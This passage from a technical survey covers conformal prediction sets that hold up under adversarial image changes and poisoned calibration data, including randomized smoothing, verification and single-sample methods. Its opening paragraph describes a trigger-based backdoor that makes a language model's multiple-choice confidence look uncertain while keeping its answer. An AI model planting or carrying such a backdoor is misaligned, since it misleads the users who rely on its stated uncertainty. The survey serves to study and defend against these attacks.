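*Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) describes such a backdoor for language models that answer multiple-choice questions. The attacker fine-tunes a clean model with two objectives. One pushes the answer probabilities towards equality when a question contains the trigger. The other preserves the model's original answer, which remains narrowly the most probable. The paper reports a 100% success rate for three kinds of trigger in four models, and measures the change in uncertainty with both entropy and conformal prediction.

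The same idea could presumably work on an image classifier. If the calibration images don't contain the trigger, the threshold doesn't change and marginal coverage holds for ordinary images. Any image with the trigger, however, gets a distorted set. The distortion would depend on the score. If the trigger made many labels almost equally likely, APS would return a large set, but LAC could return an empty one.

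Little or no work published in 2026 seems to cover poisoning or backdoor attacks on the conformal sets of image classifiers. Some recent papers instead use conformal methods to detect such attacks. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) looks for conformal prediction sets that have no label in common. This is rare with clean data, but an effective attack forces it to happen. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) searches for poisoned image–caption pairs in the training data of models that link images to text. It gives each suspicious pair a conformal p-value based on the rank of the pair's score among the scores of a reference set.

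## Prediction sets with guarantees against bounded image changes

A robust prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α even if an attacker alters the test image in any way within a stated limit. Adversarial training does not provide this guarantee. The guarantee requires larger sets and usually more computation, and current methods are practical only when the limit is small.

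### Admitting every label the clean image might have had

Suppose an attacker changes a clean image x into x̃, with ‖x̃ − x‖ ≤ r. The user receives only x̃. For each label y, the user computes a lower bound on the scores of all images within the budget:

s_low(x̃, y) ≤ min of s(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x̃‖ ≤ r

The robust set uses this bound with the ordinary threshold q̂ from clean calibration images:

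C_r(x̃) = {y : s_low(x̃, y) ≤ q̂}

The coverage guarantee still holds because the clean image x is within r of x̃, so x is one of the images x′. Therefore s_low(x̃, Y) ≤ s(x, Y) for the true label Y. By the usual rank argument, s(x, Y) ≤ q̂ with probability at least 1 − α, and whenever this inequality holds, the robust set contains Y. Only the clean image has to be exchangeable with the calibration images.

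For the earlier image, the classifier gives probabilities of 0.55 for cat, 0.25 for dog, 0.12 for fox, 0.05 for wolf and 0.03 for lynx, and LAC with q̂ = 0.80 returns {cat, dog}. If no change within the budget can move a probability by more than 0.10, the classifier might have given fox as much as 0.22 on the clean image, which is above the required 0.20. The robust set must therefore include fox, but it can leave out wolf and lynx.

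A second version does the extra work during calibration. For each calibration image, it computes an upper bound on the true label's score over all images within r of it. It sets the threshold from these bounds and compares the received image's ordinary scores with this threshold. The proof is similar. The true label's score on the altered image is at most the worst score around the clean one, and these worst scores are exchangeable. This version needs bounds only for the true labels of the calibration images, whereas the first needs them for every label of every new image. In *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, it was more than three times as fast as the first on a small CIFAR-10 test. But the user has to calibrate again to change the budget.

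Both versions can only enlarge the sets. If the minimum is exact, the first version returns the union of the ordinary sets for all images within the budget. Coverage on unaltered images then exceeds the target, often by a lot, and a loose bound on the minimum adds even more labels.

### Randomized smoothing

A network's output can change sharply between two nearby images, which makes the minimum hard to bound. Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by averaging the score over noisy copies of the image:

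s̄(x, y) = E[s(x + δ, y)]

Here δ is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in every colour value. Two nearby images have largely the same noisy copies, so their averages can't differ much, whatever the network does. For scores between 0 and 1 and a change of at most r in the L₂ norm,

Φ⁻¹(s̄(x̃, y)) ≤ Φ⁻¹(s̄(x, y)) + r/σ

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The worst case is a score that equals 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other. The average score is then the probability that the noise lands on the first side, and moving the image by r towards that side shifts the noise by r/σ standard deviations.

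Gendler, Weng, Daniel and Romano applied randomized smoothing to conformal prediction in 2022. Their method, randomized smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP), calibrates with the scores Φ⁻¹(s̄) and raises the threshold by r/σ.

With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.125, the shift is 0.5. Suppose the threshold for the average LAC score is 0.80, which is 0.84 on the Φ⁻¹ scale. Adding the shift gives 1.34, which corresponds to an average score of 0.91, so a label needs an average probability of 0.09 instead of 0.20 to enter the set. If the averages for the cat image are the five probabilities above, the set grows from {cat, dog} to {cat, dog, fox}. Doubling r to 0.25 lowers the required probability to 0.033 and adds wolf.

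More noise reduces the shift but also makes the image harder to classify. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* found that on CIFAR-10, less noise gave smaller sets at small budgets, but the sets grew faster as the budget increased.

### The missing sampling error

Nobody can compute the average over all possible noise, so in practice RSCP averages over N noisy copies of the image. This worked well in experiments, but Yan, Romano and Weng (2024), in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency*, pointed out that the original guarantee ignored the resulting error and so did not cover the procedure people ran.

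Their repair, RSCP+, treats the sampled average ŝ itself as the score. This is legitimate because calibration and test images get the same random treatment, which keeps their scores exchangeable. What remains is to link the sampled averages of the clean and altered images. By Hoeffding's inequality, a sampled average exceeds the true one by more than

b = √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

with probability at most β, and the same holds in the other direction. The method allows for one such error at the clean image and one at the altered image. It calibrates at the level 1 − α + 2β to pay for both and admits label y if

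ŝ(x̃, y) ≤ b + Φ(Φ⁻¹(q̂ + b) + r/σ)

In the example with r/σ = 0.5 and q̂ = 0.80, b is about 0.058 with β = 0.001 and 1,024 noisy copies. The right-hand side is then just above 1, so every label enters the set. With 10,000 copies, b falls to 0.019 and the right-hand side to 0.94, so the set is again {cat, dog, fox}.

Yan and colleagues found that RSCP+ alone often returned all the labels, and they proposed two remedies. One trains the network to produce small robust sets. The other uses extra held-out images to transform the base score so that fewer scores lie just above the threshold, and raising the threshold by a fixed amount then adds fewer labels. They report sets up to 4.4 times smaller on CIFAR-10, 5.5 times on CIFAR-100 and 16.9 times on ImageNet. Where the baseline returned all 1,000 ImageNet labels, a set 16.9 times smaller still contains about 59.

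### Using the whole distribution of noisy scores

The bound above uses only the average score, so it must hold for the worst distribution with that average. Suppose a label's average score is 0.80. If it scores 1 on 80% of the noisy copies and 0 on the rest, a small change to the image might raise the average to 0.91. If it scores 0.80 on practically every copy, the same change can't move the average, because the altered image's noisy copies fall in the same regions with slightly different probabilities.

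*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* introduces CAS, a method that uses this difference. It divides the range of scores into intervals, estimates the share of noisy scores in each, and bounds how much those shares can change. CAS gave smaller sets than RSCP for every budget and score tested. At the larger budgets, the RSCP sets were sometimes two or three times as large, especially on ImageNet. The main experiments used 10,000 noisy copies per image.

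The same paper extends the worst-case principle to poisoned calibration data. If at most k calibration labels may be wrong, the user sets the threshold to the highest value that the original labels could have produced. On CIFAR-10, one maliciously changed label reduced the coverage of ordinary sets from 89.7% to 87.2%, while the corrected threshold kept it at 90.0%. On clean data, the correction increased the average set size from 1.41 to 1.58 labels. The 2.5-point drop is puzzling because most of the experiments used 100 to 150 calibration images, and with that many, one label can move the threshold by only one rank and lower coverage by at most a percentage point.

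For calibration images altered within an L₂ budget of 0.12, prediction sets averaged 1.84 labels when protected against changes to three images and 3.17 when protected against changes to all of them. With protection against changes to all the images, the average rose to 7.32 of the ten labels at a budget of 0.25.

### Computing bounds through the network

Neural-network verification calculates limits on the network's outputs instead of using noise. A verifier starts with the range of values each colour can take within the budget and works through the network layer by layer. For LAC, an upper limit on a label's probability directly gives s_low. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Kuipers and colleagues, 2024) combined such verifiers with both versions of the principle. Its method works with any norm the verifier supports, whereas earlier smoothing methods covered only L₂ changes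 to images.

The table shows their results for L₂ attacks by PGD with α = 0.1, using the version that computes bounds for the test image. "Smoothing" is RSCP+ with the score transformation of Yan and colleagues. The last two rows come from *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* and are not comparable with the others, because they concern altered calibration images and use a different network, trained on noisy images:

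| Method | Images | L₂ budget | Coverage | Mean set size | Network passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sets | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 87.8% | 1.7 | 1 |
| Smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 98.3% | 8.4 | 1,024 |
| Verification | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 98.6% | 4.5 | Bound calculation |
| Ordinary sets | CIFAR-100 | 0.02 | 89.0% | 6.7 | 1 |
| Smoothing | CIFAR-100 | 0.02 | 92.5% | 26.4 | 1,024 |
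| Verification | CIFAR-100 | 0.02 | 97.1% | 22.5 | Bound calculation |
| Ordinary sets | TinyImageNet | 0.02 | 88.6% | 38.2 | 1 |
| Smoothing | TinyImageNet | 0.02 | 93.1% | 90.6 | 1,024 |
| Verification | TinyImageNet | 0.02 | 95.8% | 72.5 | Bound calculation |
| CAS (not comparable) | CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 97.7% | 3.2 | 10,000 |
| CAS (not comparable) | CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 99.6% | 7.3 | 10,000 |

Verification gave smaller and more consistent sets than smoothing on all three datasets. The smoothing method returned all the labels in some random splits and reasonable sets in others, depending on the images used to fit the transformation. Without the transformation, RSCP+ always returned all the labels.

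The comparison puts smoothing at a disadvantage, though. Jeary and colleagues set σ to twice the budget, so the threshold shift was 0.5 even for the smallest attacks. With σ = 0.25, a budget of 0.03 needs a shift of only 0.12. That much noise requires a network trained on noisy images, and theirs were trained without noise because the method is meant for a given classifier.

The attacks also lowered the coverage of ordinary prediction sets on CIFAR-10 by only about two percentage points, while the verified sets that compensated for this drop were more than twice as large. Lowering α slightly would have been enough for 90% coverage against this particular attack, but the larger sets also protect against attacks that nobody has tried.

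Verification is also slow for networks of this size. Computing the bounds took about 0.5 seconds per image for a CIFAR-10 network with two convolutional layers and 7.2 seconds for the CIFAR-100 network, compared with about 0.09 seconds for smoothing. A faster but looser verifier took 0.2 seconds on TinyImageNet. Jeary and colleagues expect that for large networks, exact verification will be infeasible and approximate bounds will be too loose to be useful.

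Another approach is to build a network whose sensitivity has a known limit. If the network's Lipschitz constant is L, changing the image by r changes the output by at most L · r. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena and colleagues, 2025) uses this bound. For example, if no logit can move by more than 0.1, the odds of any label can grow by a factor of at most exp(0.2), or 1.22, which would raise the probability of fox from 0.12 to at most 0.14. Computing the bound takes one pass through the network and no sampling, but the user has to train a network with such a limit. The budgets are similar to those in verification, around 0.02.

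### Smoothing with fewer noisy copies

Smoothing works with any network, so much of the later research tries to reduce the computation it requires. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) turn each noisy score into a yes or no. A noisy copy of the image counts as a yes for label y if its score is at most a cutoff t, and the label enters the set if the share of yes answers is at least p. The user fixes either t or p and calibrates the other.

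An attack with budget r cannot lower a label's share from p to below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). Lowering the required share from p to this value is therefore enough to make the sets robust. With p = 0.6, r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the requirement falls from 60% of the copies to 40%. The same calculation applies to every image, whereas CAS requires a separate bound for each calibration or test image.

Yes-or-no answers also allow tighter bounds on the sampling error. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski obtained small sets on CIFAR-10 with about 150 copies per image, while the sets from CAS grew considerably with fewer than 2,000 copies. The base score also no longer needs to lie between 0 and 1.

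*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) goes further with RCP1, a method that adds random noise only once to each calibration image and each new image, then applies ordinary conformal prediction with a stricter target. Because RCP1 doesn't estimate an average, it has no sampling error to correct.

The proof bounds the coverage instead of the scores. For a given clean image and threshold, let β be the probability, over the noise, that the set contains the true label. After an attack, this probability is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ). Since this function of β curves upwards, its average over images is at least its value at the average β. Calibrating at the level

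Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) + r/σ)

therefore gives coverage of at least 1 − α under attack. For α = 0.1, r = 0.25 and σ = 0.5, the level is 96.3%. For r = 0.5 it is 98.9%, a level at which sets can be very large, as the earlier RAPS results on ImageNet show. A user who prefers small sets can keep the 90% level and rely on the lower coverage that the same formula guarantees, which is 78.3% for r = 0.25.

With one noisy copy per image, RCP1 produced sets about as large as the single-certificate method did with 64 to 128. The time saved matters most for big models. One ImageNet pipeline removes the noise with a diffusion model before classifying the image with a large vision transformer. On one H100 graphics processor, it took 33 seconds to process 1,000 images with one noisy copy each and 71 minutes with 128. Zargarbashi and colleagues also report that RCP1 produced smaller sets than methods using verification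 or Lipschitz-bounded networks at small budgets on CIFAR-10. They used a vision transformer for this comparison, so a better classifier may account for part of the advantage.

With one copy, RCP1 guarantees coverage only on average over the noise, so the same image can get quite different sets on different runs. The earlier methods give a stronger guarantee in this respect, because if the ordinary set for the clean image contains the true label, so does the robust set for the altered one (apart from sampling error). An attacker can break RCP1's guarantee if the noise is fixed and the attacker knows it, so a service that uses the method has to draw fresh noise for every query.

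### Covering most changes instead of all of them

*Probabilistically Robust Conformal Prediction* (Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) requires only that the set contain the true label for most changes drawn from a chosen distribution. The method takes a quantile of the scores over changes to each calibration image, then a quantile of those results over all the images. For example, one could draw 100 random changes to each calibration image, take the 95th smallest of the true label's scores as that image's score, and then choose the threshold by the usual rank rule. Ignoring the rare worst changes gives smaller sets, and the user can choose how much robustness to give up for them.

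A guarantee that leaves out some image changes suits random disturbances such as sensor noise better than attacks, because an attacker looks for the changes it leaves out. Random sampling rarely finds these changes. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a random change of length r typically moves the image only about r/55 in any one harmful direction.

*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* calibrates on attacked images. This is another looser option, because it protects coverage only against attacks like the one simulated for calibration.

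### Is the cost worth paying on every image?

Most images that a system receives are probably unaltered, yet smoothing uses the same amount of computation on all of them. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) consider this wasteful. Their paper covers certificates that no change within the budget alters a predicted label. Prediction sets that rely on smoothing have the same problem, though the paper does not cover them.

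They replace the certificate with a cheap proxy, which approves an image if the label's probability on one noisy copy exceeds a cutoff. They choose the cutoff on a few hundred unlabelled images, using the full certificate to find out which of those are vulnerable. The guarantee is that the proxy approves an image whose label an attack has changed at most 5% of the time. The results below are for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an L₂ budget of 0.14:

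| Method | Network passes per image | Share of images certified | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 2,000 | 70.1% | For each image |
| Proxy alone | 51 | 56.1% | On average |
| Proxy, then smoothing if it rejects | 829 | 72.4% | On average |

Fifty of the 51 passes determine the label, and the proxy uses the other one. The third method certifies slightly more images than smoothing because the proxy may approve some by mistake. For the proxy alone, such mistakes affected at most 2.3% of the images tested.

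The proxy needs about 39 times less computation than smoothing, but it certifies a fifth fewer images and its guarantee holds only on average, not for each image. The loss in certified images grows with the perturbation budget. At a budget of 0.5, smoothing certified 54.7% of the images and the proxy 29.0%. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the proxy where a small error rate is tolerable, such as when checking large datasets. Losing the per-image guarantee matters less in conformal prediction, where coverage is already an average, though rare classes can fare worse than the average under both guarantees.

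### How small the budgets are

With an L₂ budget of 0.03, an attacker can change only 58 of the 3,072 values in an ordinary CIFAR-10 image file by one step (1/255) each. Jeary and colleagues also tested an L∞ budget of 0.001, about a quarter of a step, which is too small a change for an ordinary file to store. The sets still grew from 1.7 to 2.3 labels.

Smoothing can guarantee coverage for L₂ budgets of 0.25 and more. But the usual L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L₂ change of up to 1.74 on the same images, seven times the 0.25 budget. Guarding against a change that large at σ = 0.25 would shift the threshold by about 7, and every set would then include practically every label. The certified methods therefore do not cover the attacks that enlarged the sets most in the earlier experiments.

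Many realistic changes aren't small in norm either. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, give rotations and translations as examples. Moving a photograph by a few pixels hardly changes what a person sees but can change thousands of colour values substantially. The worst-case principle applies to any set of changes one can specify, including rotations, but it requires a bound on the scores for each kind of change.

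### What a certificate tells the user

Cullen and colleagues make the more basic objection that a certified label can still be wrong, and that an attacker may already have altered the image. A certificate shows only that no nearby image gets a different label, so a classifier that gave every image the same label would have all its predictions certified. They worry that words such as "guaranteed" will lead users to drop other security measures. They add that certificates can help attackers by showing where a successful change might lie, and recommend that only trusted users have access to the certificates.

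The first part of this objection applies less to robust prediction sets, because their guarantee concerns the true label. If the attacker stays within the budget, the sets contain the true label for at least 90% of images, whether or not the top label is wrong. With a useless classifier, calibration would produce sets with many labels. The worry about false security still applies, because the user can't tell from a set whether the image is unaltered, altered within the budget, or altered so much that the guarantee no longer holds.

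### Robust coverage does not limit set size

An attacker who wants to overload reviewers can still inflate robust sets. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* lists this as a limitation. Its guarantee assumes that the attacker wants to remove the true label, but a real attacker may want to enlarge the sets or target certain labels.

The defence even makes it easier for such an attacker to add labels. The robust set of a received image includes labels from the ordinary sets of images up to r away, and the received image can itself be r away from the clean one. A label can therefore enter the robust set if it belongs to the ordinary set of any image within 2r of the clean image. In the smoothing example with r = 0.125 and σ = 0.25, a label needs an average probability of 0.09 to enter the robust set, and the attacker may be able to raise a label from 0.033 to that level. Wolf, at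 0.05, could join cat, dog and fox in a set twice the size of the original.

The same bounds could show that an attacker can't add a particular label to the set, if that label's score stays above q̂ for every image within 2r of the clean one. The user has only the received image, so they would have to check every image within 3r of it, and the bounds are even looser at that distance. A hospital that refers every scan with several labels would therefore make more referrals with robust sets even without an attack, and it would have no useful limit on how many referrals an attacker could add.
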